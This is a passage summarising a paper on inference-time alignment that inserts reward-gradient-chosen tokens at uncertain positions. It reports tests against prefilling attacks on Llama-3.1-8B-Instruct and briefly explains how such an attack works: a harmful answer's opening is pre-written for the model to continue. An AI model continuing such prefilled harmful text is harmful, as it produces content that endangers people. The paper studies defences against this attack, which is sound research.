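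*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* uses entropy to choose where to intervene, as CARDS does, but it changes the text there instead of only resampling it. Search can select only from the continuations the base policy generates, and sometimes almost none of them are good. At an uncertain position, the method therefore computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the tokens, which estimates at once how each token in the vocabulary would change the score. It inserts the most promising token and lets the base policy continue to the next uncertain position. After several attempts, it keeps the segment with the highest reward.

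One of its tests forces an early mistake on the model through a prefilling attack, in which someone else writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model has to continue from there. These attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 54.0% of the time. Greedy ARGS reduced this to 43.1% and best-of-64 to 34.3%, so even 64 complete attempts often failed to recover from the bad start. The paper reports that inserting tokens matched or exceeded earlier methods overall, with especially large gains on these attacks, and that it helped the 8-billion-parameter model more than one with 3 billion. The gradients were noisy, and sampling the inserted tokens in proportion to them made the text unstable, so the method always takes the top one.
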